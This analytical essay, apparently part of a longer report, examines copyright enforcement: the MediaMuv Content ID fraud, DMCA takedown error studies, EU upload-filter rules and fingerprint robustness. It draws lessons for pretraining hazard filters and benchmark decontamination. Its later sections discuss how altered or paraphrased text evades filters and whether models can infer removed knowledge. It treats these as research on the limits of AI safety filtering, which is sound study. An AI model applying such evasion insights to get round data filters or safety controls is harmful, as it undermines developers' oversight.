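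Once they had access, the pair searched YouTube for Latin music that was not yet earning anyone money. They paid more than five helpers a share of the royalties to find and download more songs, which they registered under invented record labels. They also hired a rights-management company to administer the catalogue. In July 2017 they sent that company and YouTube three forged contracts with firms that supposedly managed some of the artists.

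TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* describes MediaMuv as working through the outside company rather than as a direct member of Content ID. In the plea agreement, however, Batista gives a sworn account of a contract with YouTube itself. If his account is right, YouTube's vetting failed as well as the outside company's.

One rights manager noticed the problem early on, according to Radio X's *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make $23 Million From YouTube* (2022), a repost of a Billboard investigation. In May 2017 the manager, who represented several of the victims and whom the article calls Gabriel, found MediaMuv claiming a client's song. He first took it for bad data, since the system often confuses songs with the same title. After finding a two-day-old Facebook page and a disconnected phone line, he asked YouTube to investigate. YouTube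 promised to help look into it, but he never learned whether it did.

Over the following year, Gabriel found hundreds of false claims on his clients' music, including claims on 15 songs at once. He reported errors to AdRev, the outside company, which repeatedly blamed MediaMuv's clerical mistakes and promised to fix them and pay his clients back. In March 2018 AdRev's president told him that the company felt comfortable with MediaMuv because it had so few problems for the size of its catalogue. YouTube applies the same reasoning to its dispute rate, and here it helped a fraud continue. Rights managers also earn 10% to 25% of the royalties they collect, which gives them a reason not to check their clients' claims closely. Prosecutors have not accused AdRev or YouTube of wrongdoing.

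Few of these claims were likely to cause a dispute, because the software had usually identified the right recording and only the owner's name was false. A fan who had posted the song without permission had no grounds to object, whoever claimed it. The real owner did, but YouTube sends claim notices to the uploader. Artists without access to Content ID also couldn't look up who was collecting money on their music. The manager of one victim, Samuray, said that MediaMuv had taken about $65,000 that he hadn't known existed.

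The scheme ended after the US tax authority investigated it, and a grand jury indicted both men in November 2021. The judge sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023), and Batista later received 46 months. About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered restitution of $3,365,352.85, roughly 14% of what the two men had taken.

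The same gap was exploited on a much smaller scale in 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes how someone used the Content ID access of a distributor, Vydia, to claim recordings by the folk singer Murphy Campbell. The songs were traditional and free for anyone to perform, but the recordings were hers. YouTube told her that she was now sharing her revenue with the "copyright owners" of the music. Vydia later released the claims and banned the user. Its founder suggested that the person had noticed Campbell's recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases and registered them first. He also said that only 0.02% of Vydia's more than six million claims were found to be invalid. That would be about 1,200 claims, counting only those that somebody discovered.

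Fraud is harder to tell from carelessness without a confession. In the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues, LatinAutorPerf appeared in 81 of the 417 claims on free classical recordings, more than twice as many as any other claimant. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with copyfraud, the false assertion of copyright over works that are free to use. But a large catalogue with careless entries could produce much the same pattern, and established publishers also made claims on these recordings.

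### Who should have access

YouTube says it restricts Content ID because of the risk of abuse, and cites as evidence the webform that any copyright owner can use to request a removal. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers rejected 6.17% of webform requests as likely false claims of ownership and another 6.48% as invalid for other reasons, such as missing information. Some abusers impersonated celebrities or companies, and others wanted to remove criticism or a competitor's video. The abuse rate was 0.96% for the Copyright Match Tool, which was available to more than three million channels, and 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform, which YouTube reserves for organisations that often make valid requests.

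These figures support the view that vetting keeps abusers out, but they include only the abuse that reviewers caught. A fraudster with convincing paperwork would make the rate look better, as MediaMuv would have done for years. Content ID has no equivalent rate, because its claims normally take effect before any reviewer sees them.

The amount of damage one participant can do matters as much as the rate of abuse. In 2025, the 295,531 people and organisations that used the webform averaged about nine removals each, while Content ID's active participants averaged about 560,000 claims each. A dishonest webform user can take down a handful of videos before a reviewer steps in, but a dishonest Content ID participant can collect money from thousands of videos, often without the real owners finding out.

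Restricting access to Content ID also has a drawback, because it leaves some music unregistered, and MediaMuv looked for exactly that music. Maria Schneider, a Grammy-winning jazz musician, and a company called Pirate Monitor sued YouTube in 2020, arguing that ordinary creators had to police their own copyrights without the tools to do it. The case also illustrated YouTube's argument for restricting access. Pirate Monitor dropped out after YouTube countersued, accusing it of using deception to get into Content ID.

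When small rights holders gain access through a distributor or rights manager, that company has to do the vetting. AdRev and Vydia both passed on false claims from their clients. One remedy Arnórsson and colleagues discuss is requiring such intermediaries to undergo audits. In the MediaMuv case, even checking with a few of the artists might have exposed the forged contracts in 2017.

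## Automated takedown notices and the European limit on upload filters

Disputes reveal only the errors that somebody challenges. Independent reviewers could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of decisions, but YouTube doesn't publish individual Content ID claims. Google's search engine is easier to study because Google sends copies of copyright complaints about its search results to a public archive. Researchers who checked a sample of these complaints by hand found something questionable in nearly 30% of them.

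European Union law, by contrast, prohibits platforms' filters from blocking lawful uploads. The rule is strict as written, but there is very little evidence on whether platforms comply with it.

### Notice and takedown at scale

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, protects online services from liability for their users' infringements. In return, a service must promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the location of the copy. For a search engine, this means deleting a link from its results, while the page stays online. The person who posted the material can respond with a counter notification, the same legal request that ends YouTube's own process. However, a search engine does not have to tell site owners that it has delisted their pages, and many presumably never find out, much like authors whose text a pretraining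 filter has removed.

In the early years, copyright owners mostly sent notices themselves. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They found that many large rights holders had handed the work to specialist firms, which use software to search the web and send notices in bulk. Google introduced bulk submission forms and a programme for trusted senders, which made notices easier to send and encouraged more of them. One notice can contain hundreds of requests, each for Google to remove a particular web address. The vast majority of these automated requests receive no substantial human review.

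### A hand-checked sample of 108 million requests

In 2002, the public archive Lumen, then called Chilling Effects, began collecting notices sent to Google. Urban and colleagues obtained the 288,675 notices that companies had shared with Lumen from May to October 2013. These contained 108,331,663 requests, 99.8% of them to Google Web Search. The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and, with a team of law students, compared each one with the requirements of the law and with the page it targeted, if that page still existed. They also checked a separate random sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where the senders were very different.

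| Problem with the request | All services | Image Search, without its most prolific sender |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one question about validity | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Targeted material clearly not the named work | 4.2% | – |
| Targeted material hard to locate or identify | 10.6% | 2.9% |
| Named work not adequately identified | 4.6% | – |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Complaint unsuitable for copyright takedown | 2.3% | 15.1% |
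| Doubtful copyright ownership | – | 6.1% |

Some requests had more than one problem, and a dash means that the study gave no separate figure.

In about one request in 25, the targeted material was plainly not the work the sender had named. At that rate, the six months of notices contained about 4.5 million such mistakes. One request meant to protect songs by the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*. Another, sent for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. A third, sent for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, targeted the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

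These mistakes differ from Content ID's because the software apparently searched for words from titles, much as a blocklist does, instead of comparing fingerprints of the works. It therefore did worst when a title consisted of common words.

About one request in 14 raised a possible fair use question. Many of these targeted remixes, mashups or cover versions, and a notable number targeted ringtones. The researchers did not attempt a full legal analysis, so the figure estimates how many requests needed a closer look, not how many uses were lawful.

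In the largest group of problems, senders often supplied the address of a page that listed many works, so Google could not tell which item they meant. Some of those pages probably did link to pirated copies. More than two-thirds of all requests targeted torrent sites or search engines for downloadable files, where a badly written request is less likely to harm anyone's lawful speech. The 28.4% is therefore not the share of requests that led to a wrongful removal.

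The study could also have missed errors. In 26% of cases, the reviewers couldn't examine the targeted material, usually because it had disappeared, so they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If all the mismatches came from the other 74% of cases, the mismatch rate among those was nearly 6%. Google also withheld duplicates and some of the requests it had refused, and these withheld requests may have included more mistakes than the rest.

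Some senders evidently paid little attention to what their software was doing. Urban and colleagues found that one firm, MarkMonitor, sent 57,555 requests aimed at four file-sharing sites during the six months studied in 2013, although the sites had shut down in 2012. Requests to delist dead pages do little harm, but these suggest that nobody had updated the list of targets. A mistaken request has almost no consequences for the sender, so senders have little reason to check.

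### People made different mistakes

Individuals and small businesses sent most of the Image Search requests, apparently without using automated detection systems. Copyright owners themselves sent 94.4% of them, but 70.2% of the requests were of questionable validity.

One person in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample. She was mostly trying to remove posts she considered defamatory or threatening, and those complaints aren't copyright claims. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%, still higher than in the mostly automated sample.

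Automated senders tended to misidentify works and web pages, while people more often misunderstood what copyright covers or what they owned. People's mistakes were also more likely to affect someone's speech. Leaving Miller aside, about a quarter of the Image Search requests targeted social media and another 15.6% personal websites or blogs.

The samples covered different services and material, so they don't show that software is better than people at the same task. But they do show that having a person make each decision is not enough if that person doesn't understand the category they are enforcing. The same would be true of someone labelling biology papers as hazardous.

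### Objections to the study

Google helped pay for the research through a gift to The American Assembly, the Columbia University institute where Karaganis worked. The Sloan Foundation also contributed. The researchers say neither funder directed their approach or reviewed the results before publication. Google still had an interest in the outcome, because it receives the notices and the study recommended stiffer penalties for people who send bad ones.

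Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critical blog post, emphasizes this connection. It also objects that the sample consists mainly of notices to Google, which is true. Urban and colleagues warn against extending their results to all notice sending. Few other companies give Lumen their notices, and Google leaves out those about YouTube.

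The post is also persuasive on fair use. A cover version normally needs a licence, and a remix may well infringe. The post cites a case in which a judge took 213 pages to assess 48 uses of copyrighted works. Student reviewers could hardly settle such questions from a web page and a short complaint. This is a good reason to treat the 7.3% as unresolved cases.

The post's statistical objections are weaker. It objects that the researchers checked only 1,826 of 108 million requests, but a random sample of that size is large enough. The sampling error for the 4.2% mismatch rate is less than one percentage point either way, so the total would be roughly 3.6 to 5.6 million mismatched requests. The post also attributes Miller's dominance of the Image Search sample to chance and argues that the researchers should have drawn another. But Miller had sent thousands of the roughly 33,000 requests in that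 group, so another random sample would have contained about the same share of Miller's requests.

*Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version, reports similar totals, with 31% of requests in the general sample and 70% in the Image Search sample raising questions. The study is best read as a historical baseline for one company's search services. It doesn't show how accurate notices are today, when there are far more of them and different firms send them.

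### Why Google's refusal rate is not an error rate

Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses from its results. Another 35% were not yet in its index, and 8% were duplicates of earlier requests. It took no action on roughly 3%.

By its own figures, Google complied with about 97% of requests, but that does not mean 97% of them were right. Its refusal rate measures how often Google found a reason to refuse, while Urban and colleagues looked for problems whether or not Google had noticed them. The Nova Southeastern University post overlooks this difference when it uses Google's compliance rate to challenge the finding that nearly 30% of notices were questionable.

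Google is also more likely to miss a mistaken request against an obscure blog than one against a well-known site. TorrentFreak reports that Google usually catches mistaken requests against sites with a certain audience and reputation, such as Wikipedia or The New York Times. Google probably approves most requests automatically unless there are clear signs of a problem, so any mistaken request that its software can't recognise is counted as successful. Some refusals may also be mistakes, in which case the refusal rate would overstate senders' errors.

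The 35% of addresses outside the index are especially hard to assess. Senders' software often finds or predicts new addresses for pirate sites before Google has visited them. Google adds these addresses to a list that keeps them out of future results, but it can't have compared the pages with the copyrighted works because it hasn't collected the pages. If we count only the requests that ended in a removal or a refusal, Google refused about 5%, not 3%.

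The overall refusal rate may be low largely because one firm chooses easy targets. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion of the addresses. It concentrates on a narrow group of sites, mostly unauthorised online libraries, and TorrentFreak considers its record good. If Google had refused none of Link-Busters' requests, it would have refused about 8% of everyone else's.

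Only an independent check of individual requests can distinguish between these possibilities. Lumen made this possible for the 2013 notices because it archived the requests themselves, including the work each sender named and the address they wanted removed. Reviewers could then disagree with both the sender and Google, which totals alone would not have allowed. Lumen is still limited because companies submit notices voluntarily and the targeted pages keep changing or disappearing.

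### The European ruling against indiscriminate filters

Notice and takedown deals with material already online. Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive goes further by making commercial platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) sets out how a platform without a licence can escape that liability. The platform must show that it made its best efforts to get permission and to keep out specific works that rights holders identified. After receiving a notice, it must also remove the work quickly and try to prevent anyone from uploading it again. Platforms less than three years old with an annual turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

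Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to strike down these filtering duties, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. The Court rejected the challenge in April 2022. Its *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) explains that platforms must in practice check uploads before publication, and that those with many uploads need automatic tools to do it. *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the Court saw no valid alternative to such tools. The Court therefore held that Article 17 restricts freedom of expression, but that its safeguards make the restriction acceptable.

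The main safeguard is a ban on measures that block lawful content at upload. The Court held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content". The Court did not set a maximum error rate.

The directive protects quotation and parody, among other uses, so the standard is accurate enforcement, which better fingerprints alone would not achieve. But the ruling concerns blocking, and it is less clear how far the Court's reasoning applies to Content ID claims that only redirect a video's revenue.

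A second safeguard is that platforms don't have to block material if they would need to make their own independent assessment of it to establish that it was unlawful. There is little left to assess when software matches an upload to a complete new film, but a review that contains scenes from the film may need such an assessment.

The comparison with pretraining filters fails here because a hazard classifier has to assess every document it scores. Article 17 doesn't cover that assessment, and a developer who leaves a paper out of its training data doesn't stop anyone from publishing or reading the paper.

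Platforms must also handle complaints. The directive's recitals, which the CJEU quotes in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), call for a prompt complaint process with human review. Rights holders should give reasons for their blocking requests, and users should have access to an impartial out-of-court procedure as well as the courts. On YouTube, by contrast, the claimant decides the initial dispute.

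The Court treated these procedures as an addition to the ban on blocking lawful content, so a platform can't justify an indiscriminate filter by letting users complain afterwards. That matters because, as YouTube's figures suggest, most people don't complain.

### Germany's protection for short excerpts

Germany tried to turn the ban into something a computer could apply. Its Copyright Service Provider Act, in force since August 2021, presumes that certain short uses are lawful. ECSA, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, lists the limits:

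- 15 seconds of a film or video
- 15 seconds of an audio track
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes for a photograph or graphic

The excerpt must normally be less than half of the work. The uploader must combine it with other material, and the use must be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income. If an upload meets these conditions, the platform generally has to leave it online until someone complains and the platform decides the complaint. Rights holders are still entitled to payment.

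Suppose someone posts a holiday video with 12 seconds of a pop song in it. Matching software can identify the song and measure the excerpt, and under the German rule the video stays up. If the excerpt were 20 seconds long, the video would lose this automatic protection, although the uploader could still mark the use as legally permitted.

The length of an excerpt doesn't determine whether its use is lawful, since a ten-second clip can infringe and a critic may have good reason to quote a minute. The rule therefore produces some errors of both kinds, but software can apply it. It also makes the rights holder act first, by complaining about a short excerpt before the platform blocks it.

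The limits were originally more generous. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *In copyright reform Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* (2020) describes a draft that allowed 20 seconds of audio or video, 1,000 characters of text and images of up to 250 kilobytes. The text limit was cut the most, to 160 characters, which reduced it from a long paragraph to a sentence or two. The draft would also have made such uses lawful through a new copyright exception. The final law only presumes they are lawful, and rights holders can challenge that presumption.

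To apply a rule like this, a platform must find and measure a match before the upload appears. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Content ID began warning uploaders about likely claims during upload only in March 2021, a few months before the German rules took effect. The blog questioned whether it was reasonable to expect the same of smaller platforms.

Pretraining filters could not adopt a similar exemption for short passages. A brief excerpt usually harms the market for a song or film less than a full copy does, but one paragraph may contain the most dangerous step in a laboratory procedure.

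### Evidence on the European rules in 2025 and 2026

Most countries have not followed Germany. *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (Nobre, 2026), written for Communia, an association that campaigns for users' rights and the public domain, compared national laws. Five of the 27 member states had specific safeguards that apply before a platform blocks an upload: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden. Another 19 repeated only the general requirement to leave lawful uploads alone, and Italy, Lithuania and Spain had no safeguard of this kind. Only Germany, Finland and Lithuania had penalties or other remedies for abuse by rights holders.

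Nobre relied partly on machine translations and did not systematically check the results with national experts, so some countries may be in the wrong group. The comparison also covers what the laws require, not what platforms do, which could differ if platforms are careful despite a vague law or if a detailed law goes unenforced. The European Pirates, a political party, also complain in their submission to the Commission, *Consultation Feedback on CDSM* (2026), that countries have implemented the filtering rules inconsistently.

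There is much less evidence about the errors the filters actually make. YouTube's worldwide copyright figures can't show whether Germany's rule reduced wrongful blocking. In 2021 the Kluwer Copyright Blog asked YouTube to break them down by country, which would have made any effect easier to see.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) gives figures for the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on how platforms moderate content. It reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. These figures cover all kinds of content and don't measure copyright filters separately.

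The Commission's own review of the directive has been slow. Only four countries met the June 2021 deadline for putting it into national law, and the last finished in August 2024. The directive barred the Commission from carrying out its full review before 7 June 2026. In *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026), the European Commission invited evidence from 18 May to 25 June and said an external study would support the review. In July, the European Commission (2026) said it was still preparing the review.

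The Commission shows little sign of wanting to reopen the argument over filters. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reported in May that it preferred a narrower initiative to revising a directive that had caused a fierce political fight. Upload filters are not among the four subjects of the second consultation, which the Commission opened in September. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists the subjects as the use of copyrighted material in AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research.

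## Altered copies and rephrased text

The European rules guard mainly against filters that block too much, but filters also miss material, often because its form has changed. Someone may compress a song, re-record it or doctor it to escape detection. A passage from a biology paper may reappear as a summary, a translation or a forum answer. Fingerprinting still matches recordings well after accidental changes, but less well after deliberate ones. The most common method for matching text fails as soon as someone rewords a sentence.

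### Which changes fingerprints tolerate

A good audio fingerprint can still identify a song after most of the changes it undergoes before reaching YouTube. The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes a classic design from the electronics company Philips. It needs only about three seconds of sound and tolerates many kinds of distortion, but it works less well with heavy noise or large changes in speed. Newer fingerprints, computed by neural networks, have reduced some of these weaknesses. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026), one such system still identified nearly every clip after the researchers sped it up or slowed it down by 15%. Another handled noise best but had the lowest accuracy when a clip started at a different moment from the reference recording.

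Images follow a similar pattern. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) compared 21 image fingerprints on a registry of 98,985 images. All of them worked almost perfectly after compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness. Most of the traditional fingerprints failed under cropping and rotation, while those made by neural networks usually still worked.

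How much alteration a system can tolerate also depends on the size of its database. If two unrelated items match with probability p, and the database holds N reference files, an unrelated upload will produce N × p false matches on average. Suppose p is one in ten million. A database of 100,000 files will then average one false match for every 100 unrelated uploads, and one of ten million files will average one for every upload. The operator of a large system therefore has to require closer matches, and so misses more altered copies. Even at a false-match rate of one in ten million, the best image fingerprint detected only 75.5% of the altered images, and the best one licensed for commercial use detected 65.0%.

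Near-copies make the trade-off between missed copies and false matches much worse. The test images came from a product catalogue, where the same artwork might appear on cases for several different phones. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unregistered images would match a registered one. One of the best methods detected 76% of altered copies when they ignored matches between these variants, and 21% when they counted those matches as false. Content ID's mix-ups between classical recordings may have a similar cause.

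### Why deliberate changes are harder

Someone trying to escape detection can look for changes that affect the fingerprint a lot and the listener very little, whereas noise and compression don't target the fingerprint. Robustness tests often omit such targeted changes. *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025) covers deliberate edits as well as background noise, but the edits are general ones, such as pitch changes, that anyone might make for other reasons.

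*Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) gives three reasons why copyright systems are especially vulnerable to such attacks. Uploaders send files directly, so no camera or microphone blurs their carefully chosen changes. Most uploads match nothing in the database, so the system can't guess when it is unsure, as a song-naming app can. And many unrelated recordings resemble each other, which leaves little room for error around the matching threshold.

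They then altered 30-second excerpts of two pop songs and tested them on two commercial systems whose workings they did not know. Both systems recognised the originals and missed the altered versions. Small changes that a listener would hardly notice fooled AudioTag, a free music-recognition service. Content ID was harder to fool, and the changes that got past it were quite noticeable, although anyone could still recognise the songs. Random noise had to be about four times as strong as the chosen changes to fool AudioTag, and about three times to fool Content ID.

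Two songs are a tiny sample, and YouTube has had seven years to improve its system. The gap between random and deliberately chosen changes is probably the more lasting result. If it holds generally, tests with ordinary noise overstate how well a fingerprint will work against someone trying to evade it.

There is less evidence on what determined uploaders achieve in practice. Grant and Mickle (2025), in *YouTube pirates are cashing in on Hollywood's summer blockbusters*, reported on a study by Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising campaigns. Its founder, Krzysztof Franaszek, found about 9,000 possible copyright violations on YouTube, which had more than 250 million views in total. They included full-length films still in cinemas and films from every major studio. More than 200,000 people watched a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* in the days after it opened. According to the research,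 uploaders cropped films and manipulated footage to avoid detection, and YouTube recommended some of the copies on its homepage.

YouTube objected that nobody could call the videos illicit without checking what each rights holder had chosen to do about them. It says rights holders allowed about 90% of the 2.2 billion videos it flagged in 2024 to stay up. Its spokesperson admitted that mistakes happen, but dismissed the report as an attempt to win customers for Adalytics. YouTube reviewed 200 of the videos, most of them full-length films, and would not say how many the rights holders had permitted. It had closed the channels that posted *Lilo & Stitch* and a *Captain America* film, but its reason was that they had broken its spam rules.

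YouTube has a point, because outsiders can't distinguish a film that Content ID missed from one that a studio found and left up for the advertising revenue. Disney seems unlikely to have made that choice for a new release in its opening days. The explanation is more plausible for older titles, and the studios did not answer the reporters' questions. The study also can't be used to calculate Content ID's recall, since nobody outside YouTube knows how many pirated films it stopped over the same months. In Adalytics' *redistributed and deleted videos on youtube*, Franaszek mainly examines whether YouTube charges advertisers for appearing on such videos without refunding them.

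### Test questions that leak into training data

Researchers know much more about how often text filters miss altered copies thanks to decontamination, the practice of searching a language model's training text for test questions and removing any matches. Developers test models on published sets of questions, and a model that was trained on those questions will score too high. The filter has an unusually clear target because the developer has a complete list of the questions, which is about as close as text comes to a set of reference files.

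The simplest method, n-gram overlap, flags any passage that shares a long enough run of words with a test question. OpenAI used a run of 13 words for GPT-3. Another method uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer then flags pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A third method, which takes more compute, is to ask a language model whether two passages amount to the same question. Checking every possible pair this way would take far too much compute, so developers first use embeddings to find the most likely matches.

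Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, compared all three and found a good example. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, includes the question "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" A public training set contains a short description of the sandwich that mentions corned beef, followed by the question "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?"

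The longest run of words the two questions share is "Reuben sandwich", so a rule that requires 10 or 13 matching words in a row misses the match. A third question, identical to the first except that it asks about cheese, would share six words in a row with the first despite having a different answer. Embeddings would probably place all three questions close together, because they all concern what goes into a Reuben. A threshold loose enough to catch the reworded question might also catch the cheese question. A language model can compare the questions' meanings. GPT-4 flagged the reworded question as a match, and a competent judge should reject the one about cheese.

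Yang and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them rewordings and half random pairs. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect method scores 1, and a method that finds none of the rewordings scores 0.

| Method | English, algebra | English, sociology | English, US history | Chinese, algebra | Chinese, sociology | Chinese, US history |
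|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, not multilingual | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| Judgement by a language model | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

The English columns cover rewordings and the Chinese columns cover translations. Word overlap found no rewordings or translations, although it had done well on exact copies. Embeddings did much better, but the first model was almost useless on Chinese. The multilingual model handled Chinese well but failed on reworded US history questions in English, where its score of 0.111 means it found at most 12 of the 100. No single threshold suited every subject. At 0.4, embeddings would flag many unrelated algebra questions, and at 0.8 they would miss reworded sociology questions.

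Only the language model was reliable throughout. But half of the pairs were true matches, so the scores overstate the precision each method would have on a real corpus, where almost no pairs match.

Models can learn from reworded text that a filter misses. Training on reworded versions of the MMLU questions raised the score of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on Chinese translations instead raised it to 80.9%. However, the model went through the reworded questions 16 times, far more exposure than it would get from stray web pages.

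Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", passages that would teach a model to solve a test problem while sharing little of its wording. The search covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, and computing the embeddings alone took two days on eight high-end processors. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

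The Olmo team had already decontaminated the data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran seven standard methods on the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Exact copies also remained in one of Olmo's datasets, which contained at least 49.5% of a set of logic puzzles word for word. The team has since fixed this error.

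They estimated that, for any given MBPP problem, about four in every 10,000 training examples were duplicates. They then fine-tuned three models on ordinary data mixed with duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test, at that same rate for each question. On the other half of the test, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained without the duplicates. Rewording the logic puzzles, however, barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the scores. Training on passages that were similar to the test questions but not duplicates brought little or no gain and sometimes did harm.

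That last result is mildly encouraging for hazard filters because it suggests that text related to a subject does not necessarily teach the subject itself. But these tests measure problem-solving, and a model may learn facts from loosely related text more easily than it learns a method.

The language model that judged the pairs was also weaker at recognising partial overlap, which could matter for hazardous text. In a check against 190 hand-labelled items, it recognised at least 96% of equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated ones, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was only part of the other. Partial overlap is common in ordinary writing, as when a textbook chapter covers one step of a procedure. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments and records of discussions can stay in the data after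 every exact question has been removed, and that several partial clues may together lead a model to the answer.

### Removing an idea instead of its wording

Copyright covers somewhat more than an author's exact wording. Translating a novel, for instance, normally requires permission. But copyright does not protect facts or ideas, so a journalist who explains a scientific paper's findings in new words does not infringe, and a copyright filter should let the article through. If the findings are hazardous, a hazard filter would have to remove both the paper and the article, because a model could learn the same thing from either.

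*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes a way to train a model on risky text so that it learns what the text means without being taught to produce it. One experiment serves as a proxy for learning about copyrighted works without copying them. Such a technique could solve much of the copyright problem, since a model can generally describe a novel's plot in its own words. It would help very little with weapons knowledge, because the developer wants to prevent the model from explaining that knowledge even in its own words.

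A classifier should handle paraphrased text better than matching does, because a reworded virology paper is still recognizable as virology. But harmless text on the subject is recognizable too, so the filter may also remove it.

Uploaders and web authors also have different motives. Someone who posts a pirated film knows about Content ID and gains by getting past it. Most people who write web pages don't know that pretraining filters exist and have no reason to disguise a page about viruses. The everyday difficulty for a hazard filter is the natural variety of summaries, translations and forum answers. The duplicates in Olmo's data are a better guide to this difficulty than the doctored pop songs, since presumably nobody wrote the duplicates to fool a filter. A determined opponent is more likely to appear after the model's release and train it further. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports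 that filtering resists such training better than unlearning does.

Natural variety can still cause misses that are concentrated in one kind of text. A filter that relied on the first embedding model in the table could have excellent recall in English but miss the same knowledge in Chinese. Each copy that Content ID misses leaves one more infringing video on YouTube without undoing the other removals, whereas the copies that a pretraining filter misses might teach the model everything that the removed ones would have.

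Developers can also add new wordings themselves. Yang and colleagues found that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples generated by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in a well-known programming test. Spiesberger and colleagues expect such duplicates to be more common now that developers generate rephrased text on a large scale. If the model that writes this text knows hazardous biology, the developer would need to filter its output as carefully as web text.

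### Facts that no single document states

Removing every paraphrase might still not be enough, because a model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. One distance only places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle, but several together identify it as Paris. The model could then name Paris and answer other questions about the city without being given the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models trained only on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function and compute its inverse.

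"Connecting the Dots" tested whether a developer can censor dangerous knowledge by removing it from training data. A model finetuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could name the city. Each distance is harmless, so a filter that judges documents one at a time could make no mistakes and the model would still learn the city.

There are several reasons to doubt that a model would recover hazardous knowledge as easily. The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. Their training data consisted of clear hints about one hidden fact, while hints on the web are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The model had also already learned about Paris, so it only had to identify the city, whereas a model trained on filtered text would have to reconstruct something it had never learned.

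*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) strengthens this last objection. It found that in many published cases, fine-tuning had simply pushed the model's internal activity in one constant direction, towards a general concept. This helps only if the model already has the concept.

Later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to make sense of examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on insecure code could report that the code they wrote was insecure. Much of this work concerns models' own behaviour or fictional chatbots, and it does not show whether a model could rebuild scientific knowledge that a developer had removed. Current models also reason far better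 than those of 2024, so the failures in the early experiments don't reliably predict what a new model could piece together. The most direct test is to train a model on filtered text, then question it about what was removed.

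## The Deep Ignorance experiment: removing biothreat text before training

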